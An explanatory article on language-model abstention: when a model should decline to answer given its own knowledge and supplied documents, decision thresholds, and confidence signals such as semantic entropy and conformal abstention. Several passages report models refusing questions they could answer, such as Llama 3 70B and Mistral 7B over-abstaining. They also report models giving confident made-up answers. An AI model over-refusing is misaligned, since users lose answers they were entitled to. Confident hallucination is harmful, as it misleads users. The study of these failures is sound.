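# When language models decline to answer: judging what the model knows and judging the text it is given

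## When should a language model decline to answer?

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, writes text one small piece at a time. Developers train it by adjusting billions of internal numbers (its weights, or parameters) until it predicts the next word well across a very large collection of writing. The model learns many facts in the process, and people now ask it factual questions much as they would look something up. But a model will often produce an answer whether or not it has learned the relevant fact, and a false answer reads as smoothly as a true one. It can instead abstain, which means declining to answer, for example by replying "I don't know".

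In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for the birthday of the paper's first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. Over three attempts, the model gave three different dates, all wrong. Researchers call such an answer a hallucination, meaning a plausible falsehood presented as fact. The model was answering closed-book, which means it could use only its parametric knowledge, or what it can recall from training.

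Birthdays are hard for a language model to recall because they follow no pattern. It can't work out a stranger's date of birth the way it can work out the spelling of a word it has rarely seen. Kalai and colleagues use this to derive a rough lower bound on hallucination. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model that has completed only the first stage of training can be expected to hallucinate on at least a fifth of birthdays.

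Suppose the same question comes with a document. If the document is a short biography that includes the date of birth, the model can read the answer there and hardly needs its memory. Papers call such supplied text the context. Often a search system fetches documents for each question and places them in the prompt, which is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. But the search might return a page about Kalai's doctoral dissertation that doesn't give his birthday. The model then has only its memory, which does not contain the date, so it should decline. Search therefore makes the problem rarer but doesn't remove it. Kalai and colleagues point out that a test that gives no credit for "I don't know" still rewards a guess whenever the search has failed.

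People also want models to decline for quite different reasons. *Know Your Limits*, a survey of abstention by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), separates declining for lack of knowledge from refusing harmful requests, which depends on human values and is a different subject.

### Four cases

A model may or may not know the answer, and the text it is given may or may not contain it, which makes four cases. Two papers from overlapping teams at Seoul National University build their experiments on these cases: *When to Speak, When to Abstain* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2024) and *Reliability Across Parametric and External Knowledge* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025).

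| | The text holds the answer | The text does not hold the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **The model knows the answer** | Answer; if memory and text disagree, follow the text | Answer from memory and ignore the text |
| **The model does not know** | Answer from the text | Abstain |

The 2025 paper prefers the text when it disagrees with what the model knows, because a document can be newer than the model's fixed weights and closer to what the user has in mind. Both papers also assume that the supplied text is true. Without that assumption, the top left cell becomes much harder, since a model that always follows the text will repeat its errors.

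Only the bottom right cell calls for abstention. In practice models tend to abstain in the cell above it as well. When Kim and colleagues told Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, to reply "unanswerable" if the text was unhelpful and it did not know the answer itself, the model abstained on 43.3% of the questions that it did know but had received with an unhelpful text. It had apparently taken the poor document as a reason to stop, although the instruction gave two conditions. (Some operators do want answers from their own documents and nothing else, a law firm for instance. For them the whole right-hand column calls for abstention. That is a choice about what the system is for, and it throws away correct answers.)

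The table treats "the model knows" as a plain fact, but nobody can look in the weights to check whether a given birthday is there, so studies infer it from the model's answers. In the 2025 experiments, researchers asked the model each question ten times without a document, allowing its replies to vary randomly, and counted the correct answers. They classed a question as "known" to that model if at least seven answers were correct and "unknown" if none were, and left the rest out of the analysis of the four cases. The 2024 paper takes the same approach and extends it to the documents. It counts a text as relevant if the model answers correctly often enough when given the text, and as irrelevant if the model never does.

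This is a sensible way to build an experiment, but it affects what the results mean. It requires the correct answers, so a system in use cannot apply it to a new question. It also depends on the model and the prompt, and a different phrasing might bring out a fact that ten samples missed. With only ten samples, a model that answers a question correctly 10% of the time has about a 35% chance of never getting it right, and the question is then counted as unknown. The larger problem is probably that the experiment drops questions the model gets right in one to six tries out of ten. These are the questions where it is hardest to say whether the model should answer, so dropping them makes the decision look clearer than it is.

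### Two questions a system can ask

A working system cannot look up which cell it is in, so it has to estimate. Methods for doing this fall into two families. Uncertainty methods estimate whether an answer is likely to be right by looking for signs that the model is uncertain, such as giving three different birthdays for the same person in three attempts. Relevance methods estimate whether the text supports an answer. They check whether the document is on topic and, more importantly, whether it contains enough information to settle the question, which researchers call sufficient context.

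Wen and colleagues place uncertainty under the perspective of the model's knowledge, and irrelevant or insufficient text under the perspective of the query. The two perspectives can lead to different decisions about whether to answer. If a user asks for the capital of France and attaches an article about cheese, a relevance check will correctly find that the article does not help. A system that abstains for that reason will withhold an answer that almost any model would get right, whereas an uncertainty method would allow it. In the example of the dissertation page and the birthday, the relevance check is easier because it only has to find that the page gives no date, while an uncertainty method must detect a gap in the model's memory.

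A model needs both checks to abstain only in the correct cell. A relevance method can tell the left column from the right, and an estimate of what the model remembers can tell the top row from the bottom. Yet most research has studied the two checks separately. *Twin Worlds* (2026), which proposes a method for questions with supplied evidence, notes that most work on abstention leaves out how that evidence affects what the model generates.

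### How sure is sure enough?

A system that has estimated its chance of being right still needs a rule for when to answer. The standard rule comes from Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), which studies pattern recognition systems that may reject an input instead of classifying it. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) surveys the branch of machine learning that has grown from this idea.

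The rule follows from a scoring scheme. Give +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong answer, where λ (lambda) says how many right answers it takes to make up for one wrong one. Let p be the probability that the answer is right. The expected score for answering is then

p − λ(1 − p)

and abstaining is worth 0. Answering is the better choice when the expression is above zero, which is to say when

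p > λ / (1 + λ).

The right-hand side is the threshold. If λ = 3, one error cancels three correct answers, and the threshold is 0.75. The system should withhold an answer with p = 0.7, even though it is more likely right than wrong, because its expected score is 0.7 − 3 × 0.3 = −0.2. An answer with p = 0.8 has an expected score of 0.8 − 3 × 0.2 = +0.2, so the system should give it.

When λ = 0, the threshold is zero and any guess is worth making. Most tests of language models have worked this way. A blind guess at a birthday is right about once in 365 times, so on such a test it scores slightly better on average than abstaining, but a penalty of more than 1/364 of a point would make it score worse. Thresholds below one half are useful only because most questions have many possible answers. On a yes-or-no question, the likelier answer always has a probability of at least one half, so abstaining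 can improve the expected score only when the threshold is above one half, as Jiang (2026) notes about Chow's rule in *Answer or Abstain*.

The right λ depends on how much harm an error does, and no formula can determine it. In *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents*, Song, Ward and colleagues (2026) apply the rule to models that answer clinical questions by querying a hospital database. They use λ = 1, 4 and 9, which give thresholds of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. Without a confidence threshold, 46% of the answers from their strongest system, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, were wrong. Its average score per question was slightly above zero at λ = 1 but −3.02 at λ = 9, compared with +0.03 for a system that refuses everything.

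That +0.03 is above zero because their scheme also gives a point for declining a question that the database cannot answer. If a question has probability ε of being unanswerable, this bonus raises the expected score for abstaining from 0 to ε, so the system should answer only when p is at least (λ + ε)/(1 + λ). For λ = 3 and ε = 0.1, the threshold rises from 0.75 to 0.775.

Papers also write the basic rule on different scales, so the same scheme, with the same threshold t, can look like several. Kalai and colleagues start from the threshold and set the penalty at t/(1 − t), which is the formula above solved for λ. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) gives 1 − t for a right answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, which are the same scores multiplied by 1 − t. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) describes a newer version of the Kalai proposal in which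 a right answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention t, which adds t to each score on the previous scale.

The rule does not provide p, the model's probability of being right. Song and colleagues stress that the rule is optimal only for honest probabilities, and Moon stresses that an observer cannot see p. A system has to use its confidence, which is an estimate of p and may be wrong. If its confidence is calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are right. If only 60% are right and λ = 3, the system will still give those answers, expecting to gain 0.2 on each, but it will lose 0.6 on each on average and would do better to decline.

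In principle, p reflects both the model's memory and the supplied text, so one threshold could govern all four cases. But a relevance check is not enough to determine p, because the model may remember an answer that the text lacks or misread a text that is sufficient.

### Counting what abstention gains and loses

Raising the threshold removes wrong answers, but also some right ones. Three measures quantify this effect, and an invented example shows how they relate. In the example, a model is given the same 100 questions twice, once with abstention forbidden and once with it allowed.

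| | Would have been right | Would have been wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Answered** | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| **Abstained** | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| **Total** | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Coverage is the share of questions that the system answers, here 60%. Selective accuracy is the share of answered questions that it gets right, here 50 out of 60, or 83%. The survey by Wen and colleagues lists this measure as reliable accuracy. Over-refusal is abstaining on a question that the model would have answered correctly, which happened on 10 of the 60 questions that the model could get right, or a sixth.

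At λ = 3, the model that must always answer scores 60 − 3 × 40 = −60. With abstention it scores 50 − 3 × 10 = +20. A system that abstained on exactly the right questions would score 60, which is 40 points higher. The model loses 30 of those points to wrong answers it still gave and 10 to over-refusal. A smaller penalty reduces the loss from wrong answers, and at λ = 0 only the 10 points lost to over-refusal remain.

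Real figures can be just as lopsided. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), the company's summary of the Kalai paper, compares two OpenAI models from that year on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Per 100 questions, gpt-5-thinking-mini gave 22 right answers and 26 wrong ones and abstained on 52. The older o4-mini gave 24 right and 75 wrong and abstained once. o4-mini has slightly higher plain accuracy, 24% to 22%. Its coverage is also higher, 99% to 48%, but its selective accuracy is lower, 24% to 46%. With any penalty above about 0.04 of a point per error, gpt-5-thinking-mini scores higher. At λ = 3, both models score well below zero, so either would have scored higher by declining every question.

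That comparison leaves out over-refusal, which can't be calculated from the published shares. The model might have answered some of the 52 abstentions correctly, but finding out how many would take a second run in which it has to answer every question. Definitions of over-refusal also differ. The survey's definition relies on human labels for which questions deserve an answer, so it counts an abstention as excessive even when the model would have got the question wrong, and a model that judged its own limits correctly can look overcautious.

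## How can a system estimate whether the model knows the answer?

Chow's rule needs the probability that an answer is right. When a model answers closed-book, the evidence for that probability has to come from the model itself. Researchers have looked at the probabilities it computes while writing, at the answers it gives to the same question on other attempts, at what it writes when asked about its own answer, and at the numbers inside it. Each of these yields a confidence signal, a score that ought to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. (Whether a model acts on such a signal when told to is a separate matter, and a supplied text can distort all of them.)

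### Token probabilities

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the system picks one. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole answer. This takes almost no extra computation, because the model already computes the token probabilities. But the system needs access to them, which companies don't always provide. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, could not get them for GPT-4 when they ran their experiments.

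The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each below one, so a long answer gets a low probability even if it is right. The usual remedy is to average the logarithms of the token probabilities instead of adding them up, which has worked fairly well in practice although there is little theory behind it. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) reports that, for an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on multiple-choice science questions, using the average instead of the sum reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.58 to 0.38, which is still large.

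A more basic problem is that these probabilities are for particular wordings, while the user cares about meaning. In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) give the example of a model that answers a question about the capital of France with "Paris" (probability 0.5), "It's Paris" (0.4) or "London" (0.1). The first two answers mean the same thing, so the model assigns Paris a total probability of 0.9, although no single wording gets more than 0.5.

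### Agreement among several answers

A system can also ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and see whether the answers agree. The three different birthdays in the opening example are an example of disagreement. A simple version takes the model's most likely answer, samples ten more and counts how many match it. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, call this the match count, and use the model itself to judge whether two answers are the same.

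Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced, summarises the whole spread of answers in one number. It takes three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the question, typically ten.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, given the question. Kuhn and colleagues left this to a small language model trained to judge implication, which agreed with their own labels on 92.7% of the trivia answers they checked.
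3. Compute the entropy of the groups, −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of the answers in each group.

Suppose that ten answers to a birthday question fall into three meanings: six give 3 May, three give 5 March and one gives 12 June. The entropy is

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats

The entropy is measured in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. It would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and ln 10, or about 2.30, if all ten differed. The system abstains when the entropy is above a threshold.

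Counting answers in this way is the "discrete" version of the method, which Farquhar and colleagues proposed for models that do not reveal token probabilities. The standard version adds up the token probabilities within each group, and the two perform about equally well. (The formula in the 2023 paper gave every group equal weight whatever its probability, which would make the example 1.34. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues pointed out the mistake, and the 2024 formula has the weights.)

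A model's answers to the same question tend to vary more in meaning when it gets the question wrong. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, ten answers from a 2022 model with 30 billion parameters had 3.89 distinct meanings on average when the model was wrong and 1.89 when it was right. The program that groups answers by meaning can make mistakes, though. Farquhar and colleagues describe a question about the launch of a television service. Some of the sampled answers were "1998" and others were "1 October 1998". The program counted these as different meanings and wrongly flagged the answer.

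Entropy is also measured for the question as a whole, so it is the same for every answer. In the birthday example, it is 0.90 whether the system is about to give the date that came up six times or the one that came up once. The match count is a more direct measure for judging a particular answer.

Both methods need about ten extra answers per question. Grouping the answers can take up to 45 comparisons, but a small model can do those quickly. Researchers at Oxford have since looked for shortcuts, including "semantic entropy probes", which The Decoder's *Researchers develop low-cost method to detect AI hallucinations* describes as detecting the same uncertainty with less computation.

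For multiple-choice questions, two prompts may be enough to estimate whether the model knows the answer. In *Second Guess* (Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026), the system gives the model a question with four options, then repeats it with "I don't know" added at a random position. If the model's choice changes in any way, the system abstains. Across four small models (2 to 8 billion parameters) and four question sets, this cut wrong answers from 40% of all questions to 20%, but it also withheld originally correct answers on about 9% of all questions. The combined share of wrong answers and withheld correct answers fell by 10.8 percentage points, compared with 7.7 when the model was asked to check its own answer.

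The models rarely chose "I don't know". On one set, a Qwen model switched 2 of its wrong answers to that option and 21 to other options. So the new option mostly led the model to change answers in which it had little confidence. The gain shrinks as models improve, and a Qwen model that already got about 85% of one set right gained nothing. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal left out methods that sample many answers because they take more computation, so it is unclear how much worse two prompts perform than ten samples.

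### Asking the model, or reading its internal state

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, show the model a question with its own proposed answer and ask whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false. P(True) is the probability that the model gives to (A). For the Anthropic models of the time, P(True) was mostly near one half and told little about correctness until the prompt included solved examples. It improved further on short questions when the model first saw several of its other attempts. Judging its own answers is harder for a model than judging answers from another source, because its mistakes are ones it already found plausible. If token probabilities are unavailable, the system can ask several times and count how often the model replies "True". *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*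 (2026) includes this variant.

P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is the estimated probability that a model will answer a question correctly, computed before it answers. Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each training question. If 20 were right, they trained the model on 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". An extra output added to the model learned to compute the probability from the model's internal state at the end of the question. A system can use P(IK) to decide whether to run a search, for example, instead of having the model answer. Strictly, P(IK) predicts whether the model will succeed, which doesn't always require knowledge. If asked for any composite number up to 100, a model that picks a number in that range at random will be right about three times in four, even if it can't tell which numbers are composite.

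A probe does much the same without changing the model. As a model reads and writes, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Farquhar and colleagues took the last of these lists for each question and fitted a logistic regression, a simple statistical formula, to predict whether the answer would be right. The fitted probe takes almost no computation to run, but the method requires access to the activations and a set of questions with known answers.

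Finally, the system can ask the model to rate its own confidence. The prompt in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) gives the model the question and its full response, and asks for a confidence from 0 to 100. This works with any model that can follow the instruction. If token probabilities are available, they can make the rating finer-grained. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses them to average over the ten possible first digits after the decimal point, so a model that gives equal probability to ratings in the 0.7s and the 0.9s gets 0.85. The system can also skip the rating and count hedges such as "perhaps" in the answer, as Tomani, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024) did in *Uncertainty-Based Abstention in LLMs Improves Safety and Reduces Hallucinations*.

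| Signal | What the system needs | Extra work per question |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Token probabilities | None |
| Match count | A way to tell whether two answers match | About ten more answers |
| Semantic entropy | A way to group answers by meaning | About ten more answers, up to 45 comparisons |
| Second Guess | A multiple-choice question | One more prompt |
| P(True) | Token probabilities, preferably solved examples | One more prompt |
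| P(IK) | The model's weights, many questions with known answers | Almost none |
| Probe | Activations, some questions with known answers | Almost none |
| Stated confidence | Nothing | One short prompt |

### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence signal can be well calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often the answers are right, or good at discrimination, meaning that it separates right answers from wrong ones. It can have either quality without the other. Suppose that a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. A signal that assigns 60% to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but it is useless for abstention because any threshold accepts either all the answers or none. A signal that assigns 99% to each right answer and 95% to each wrong one is badly calibrated, but a threshold between those two values separates the right answers from the wrong ones perfectly.

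At λ = 3, where the threshold is 0.75, the inflated signal leads the system to answer every question and score −60, the same as it would with no signal. Raising the threshold to 0.97 brings the score to 60, the best possible. The flat signal can't reach that score at any threshold, because it has the same value for every question.

The common measure of discrimination is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The flat signal gets 0.5, which is chance, and the inflated one gets 1. For calibration, papers usually report the expected calibration error (ECE), which is calculated by sorting answers into groups by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. The flat signal has an ECE of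 0, and the inflated one has an ECE of about 0.39.

For abstention, discrimination matters most, because developers can repair calibration afterwards. For example, models tend to become overconfident after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Kadavath and colleagues found that flattening all of a model's probabilities by the same factor largely restored calibration on three tests. Tomani and colleagues found that RLHF made Llama 2, Meta's model of 2023, more confident and its answers less varied, but the AUROC of semantic entropy on TriviaQA rose from 0.78 to 0.85.

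### Which signal ranks answers best?

In the studies of 2023 and 2024, semantic entropy usually scored highest. Farquhar and colleagues tested open models of that period and found that its AUROC averaged 0.790 across 30 combinations of models and question sets, compared with 0.698 for P(True), 0.691 for token-based entropy that ignores meaning, and 0.687 for the probe. The probe did even worse when its training questions came from a different set, and P(IK) has the same weakness. Trained on trivia alone, P(IK) reached 0.864 on new trivia questions but only 0.606 on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage.

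The signals rank differently on newer models. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) compares them on SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions in many subjects), BBEH (hard reasoning puzzles) and OlympiadBench (competition problems). The table gives each signal's lowest and highest AUROC across the three benchmarks.

| Model | Stated confidence | Semantic entropy | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.62–0.79 | 0.67–0.79 | 0.55–0.70 |
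| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.66–0.81 | 0.66–0.73 | not available |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 0.67–0.81 | 0.68–0.78 | 0.58–0.71 |

Asking a model to state its confidence as a number now works about as well as sampling several answers and grouping them by meaning (semantic entropy), and it takes much less computation. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, it works better on two of the three datasets. The stated confidence can still be far from the actual share of correct answers. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, its expected calibration error (ECE) was as high as 0.39, on a dataset where semantic entropy had an ECE of 0.14. P(True) does worse on every dataset where the paper reports it.

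These are mostly tests of reasoning, so they do not show which signal is best for remembered facts such as birthdays. Results are also hard to compare across papers. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) audits published comparisons and finds that "token probability" can mean the probability of the answer option, an average over a whole chain of reasoning, or a share of ten samples. A team choosing a signal should probably test two or three on its own questions.

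### Setting the threshold

Whatever the signal, the system needs a cut-off, and the safest way to find one is to test the model on held-out questions, which have known answers and were not used to build the signal. Suppose a hypothetical model is right on 90% of these questions when all ten samples agree, 78% when eight or nine agree, and 55% when six or seven agree. At λ = 3, the system should then answer when at least eight agree. This method works even if the share of samples that agree differs from the probability that the answer is right.

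Some operators would rather fix an error rate than a price per error. They could choose the lowest threshold that keeps errors on the held-out questions below, say, 10%, but with few questions that threshold may owe something to luck. Conformal abstention, the method of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues, corrects for this. With n held-out questions and a target rate α, it takes the lowest threshold at which

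(wrong answers given + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The correction amounts to assuming that the system will answer the next question wrongly. With 99 held-out questions and a target of 10%, the system may give at most 9 wrong answers. With the same target and fewer than 9 held-out questions, the only threshold that qualifies is one that makes the system decline every question.

This guarantees that the expected error rate on a new question is at most α. The guarantee holds for any model and any signal, but with a poor signal the system has to decline more questions to meet the target. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues tested this with Google's Gemini Pro on a set of scheduling puzzles with some long answers. They set a 10% target and used 3,200 questions to choose the threshold, so many that the correction hardly matters. The system declined 11% of questions when it used the match count and 23% when it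 used token probability, with similar error rates. On TriviaQA, where answers are short, the two signals did about equally well.

The guarantee depends on one assumption, that the held-out questions and the new one are exchangeable, meaning they are like draws from the same source and their order carries no information. If the threshold was set on trivia, the guarantee doesn't cover legal questions. For example, after training on trivia, P(IK) gave uniformly low scores on LAMBADA, so with a threshold chosen on trivia the model would have declined far too often there.

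The method bounds the rate of wrong answers among all questions, including those the system declined. The system in the previous section's example, with 10 wrong answers in 100 questions, meets a 10% target even though one in six of the answers it gave was wrong. The bound is also an average over possible held-out sets, so an unlucky set can give a worse rate. Stricter versions hold with high probability for the particular set used.

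A person or program must also judge which held-out answers are right. On the scheduling puzzles, a standard word-overlap score misjudged 45 of 100 answers that the researchers checked by hand. They switched to a language model as judge, which misjudged 4. They calculated that the true error rate could exceed the measured one by up to 5 percentage points, which is large compared with a target of 5% or 10%.

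### When the model repeats one false answer

If a model has learned a common misconception, it may give the same false answer ten times out of ten. The entropy is then 0 and the match count is perfect. Farquhar and colleagues aim their method only at what they call confabulations, wrong answers that are arbitrary, meaning another random draw would change them. In the University of Oxford's announcement (2024), Farquhar said, "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that."

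How many errors escape in this way? A figure from Tomani and colleagues gives some idea. Llama 2 answered 84.4% of the TriviaQA questions correctly. When the system declined the quarter with the highest semantic entropy, accuracy on the rest rose to 92.6%. Per 100 questions, that means it removed about 10 of the 16 wrong answers, along with 15 right ones. The other 6 wrong answers were among those the model seemed surest of. (By the scoring rule of the previous section, the exchange is worth making only if an error costs more than about 1.5 right answers.)

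Semantic entropy can do no better than chance. In *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods, it had an AUROC of 0.46 on one dataset. Its ECE there was 0.92, and about 98% of answers were wrong on average across thresholds. Those figures are consistent with a model that repeatedly gave much the same false answers. Tomani and colleagues found similar AUROCs, from 0.43 to 0.46, on grade-school arithmetic problems.

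Asking the model to check its answer may not help much, because the check relies on the same weights that hold the misconception. A probe has a better chance in principle, because it learns from examples of the model's errors, including consistent ones. But Farquhar and colleagues found that their probe did worse overall than semantic entropy, and they conclude from this that arbitrary errors made up a large part of the mistakes of 2023 models. That proportion may well have changed since.

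These errors affect where a conformal threshold is set, because they also occur among the held-out questions, but the threshold does not remove them either. If the model gives unanimous false answers to more than a share α of those questions, a system that uses the match count can meet the target only by declining every question.

### When the question is at fault

A model's answers can also vary because the question has several correct ones. If a model is asked ten times to name a European capital, an example from Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues, and answers Paris six times, London three times and Rome once, the semantic entropy is 0.90 nats. This is the same as for the uncertain birthday, though every answer is right. Statisticians distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing information, from aleatoric uncertainty, which lies in the thing being predicted. Farquhar and colleagues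 say that their method does not separate the two, and *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) classifies semantic entropy as a measure of aleatoric uncertainty.

Unanswerable questions cause a different problem, because a model may respond to them quite consistently. Tomani and colleagues used SelfAware, a set of answerable and unanswerable questions from *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2023). Semantic entropy separated the two with an AUROC of only 0.60, while counting hedge words reached 0.75 in the chat version of Llama 2. Semantic entropy did better at separating right answers from wrong ones, where hedge words were close to useless.

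A system should ask the user if the question is unclear, and search if the model lacks the fact. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can distinguish these cases. Its benchmark, UA-Bench, has over 3,500 questions from six datasets. Some have a definite answer that is hard to reach without a search or strong reasoning, and others are ambiguous or lack information. The model must answer, state that the question is flawed, or state that the answer is beyond its ability.

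Ren and colleagues tested 18 models and scored each on how well it recognised flawed questions and how well it recognised its own failures. Both are F1 scores, which combine how many cases the model finds with how often it is right when it flags one. These are some of the results on questions of knowledge:

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Flawed questions (F1) | Own limits (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10.4 | 78.2 | 66.6 |
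| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.3 | 74.2 | 67.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.4 | 69.8 | 48.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 32.3 | 72.0 | 29.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.4 | 69.8 | 4.0 |

Gemini 3 Flash knew the most by far but was among the worst at recognising what it did not know. Ren and colleagues conclude from the table that models are reasonably good at spotting flawed questions and weak at recognising their own limits. The claim about flawed questions seems generous. By their formula, a program that called every question flawed would score 66.7 in the third column and 0 in the fourth, close to Qwen3-8B's scores. A program that never answered and chose between the two labels at random would score 50 in both, and eight of the 18 models average less than that on these questions.

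The paper also reports that "thinking" modes, in which a model reasons at length before answering, often make models worse at recognising their own limits. On mathematical questions, this was true of all five sizes of Qwen3 tested with and without thinking. The largest model's score for recognising its limits fell from 84.8 to 0.0, though its accuracy rose slightly. On knowledge questions, three of the five sizes improved with thinking.

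Models sometimes mistake their own lack of knowledge for a flaw in the question, and sometimes do the reverse. Models that did not know which joke someone removed from Wikipedia's page on dragons on a leap day before 2008 often called the question vague or unverifiable, though it has a definite answer. When a word problem about two chocolate makers left out a number needed to solve it, models tended to introduce algebraic symbols and then attribute the failure to their own inability to work out the values. Training on rewritten mathematics problems reduced such errors, but on knowledge questions it raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's score for recognising its own limits only from 7.6 to 20.7.

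## Can a model be told to answer only when it is confident?

In the methods described in the previous section, a program outside the model computes a score and withholds the answer if the score is too low. Writing "answer only if you are sure" in the prompt would be simpler, but it works only if the model has some internal estimate of whether it is right and acts on that estimate when told to. Probes and repeated sampling suggest that models have such an estimate, but it is less clear whether they act on it.

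### Warnings, ratings and step-by-step reasoning

Madhusudhan, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?*, tested several kinds of instruction on models from 2023 and 2024. They built Abstain-QA, a set of 2,900 multiple-choice questions. Each question has five options, one of which is always "I don't know / none of the above". In half of the questions, they replaced the correct option with a wrong one, so declining is the only right response. The questions come from PopQA (facts about people, places and works), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and a new set on the ragas, or scales, of Carnatic music.

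The researchers changed the prompt in three ways. They added a warning about the consequences of a wrong answer, asked the model to rate its confidence from 1 to 5, or asked it to reason step by step. When they asked for a rating, they counted any answer rated 3 or less as an abstention. The table gives results in per cent on MMLU for the largest and smallest of the six models.

| Prompt | GPT-4 Turbo: right if answerable | GPT-4 Turbo: declined if unanswerable | Mistral 7B: right if answerable | Mistral 7B: declined if unanswerable |
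|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 77.0 | 26.0 | 46.6 | 18.6 |
| Warning | 75.0 | 38.6 | 26.6 | 71.4 |
| Confidence rating | 74.2 | 30.6 | 47.8 | 21.0 |
| Step by step | 80.8 | 39.4 | 47.0 | 26.2 |
| Step by step and warning | 79.2 | 59.0 | 34.2 | 55.4 |

Reasoning and a warning together more than doubled the share of unanswerable questions that GPT-4 Turbo declined, with no overall loss of right answers. The warning alone made Mistral 7B decline even more of them, but its right answers fell by 20 points. The published rates imply that it also declined 57% of the answerable questions, up from 9%, so it had mostly become reluctant to answer anything. A harsher version of the warning tended to help the larger models and to work less well on the smaller ones. The confidence ratings changed little, and Madhusudhan and colleagues conclude that these models could not accurately express their uncertainty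 as numbers.

Improving abstention also reduced correct answers more on unfamiliar material. With reasoning and a warning, GPT-4 Turbo declined 85% of the unanswerable Carnatic questions, up from 33%, but it answered 33% of the answerable ones correctly, down from 48%.

However, the test combines "I don't know" and "none of the above" in one option, so a model that knows the answer can choose that option because it sees that the answer is missing. This is probably part of the reason GPT-4 Turbo, when warned, declined 98% of the unanswerable questions on PopQA, where it got about nine in ten of the answerable ones right. The results are therefore weaker evidence of whether a model can notice its own ignorance than the test suite's name suggests.

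### Announcing what an error costs

An instruction to answer "only if sure" leaves open how sure the model must be. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) try to set that threshold by stating a score for each outcome in the prompt. In their main setting, a right answer scores +1, a wrong one −1 and "I don't know" +0.4. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is p − (1 − p), which is higher than the 0.4 for "I don't know" only when p is above 0.7. The prompt also asks for a confidence with each answer and lists five principles, such as making no assumptions without evidence.

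Every question in their tests has an answer. Whenever the model abstained, the researchers asked for its best guess so they could count over-refusals directly. The table shows results (in per cent) on open-ended PopQA questions for their prompt and for a simple instruction to say "I don't know" when uncertain.

| Model | Prompt | Answered | Wrong among answered | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers withheld |
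|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | Simple | 29.0 | 22.0 | 87.7 | 53.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | I-CALM | 56.4 | 35.5 | 63.6 | 19.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Simple | 70.4 | 32.5 | 47.0 | 16.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | I-CALM | 70.6 | 32.2 | 50.1 | 12.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | Simple | 0.2 | 12.1 | 100.0 | 99.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | I-CALM | 44.7 | 51.5 | 68.5 | 19.5 |

The same simple instruction made one model decline 30% of the questions and another practically all of them. The longer I-CALM prompt gave more moderate results, but whether that is an improvement depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized. Per 100 questions, GPT-5 mini gave 22.6 right and 6.4 wrong answers with the simple instruction, and 36.4 right and 20 wrong with I-CALM. If each wrong answer cancels one right answer (λ = 1), the two prompts score about the same. If it cancels three (λ = 3), the simple instruction scores +3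 and I-CALM −24. Zong and colleagues consider the simple instruction too cautious. This is clearly true for Llama, but for GPT-5 mini it depends on the choice of λ.

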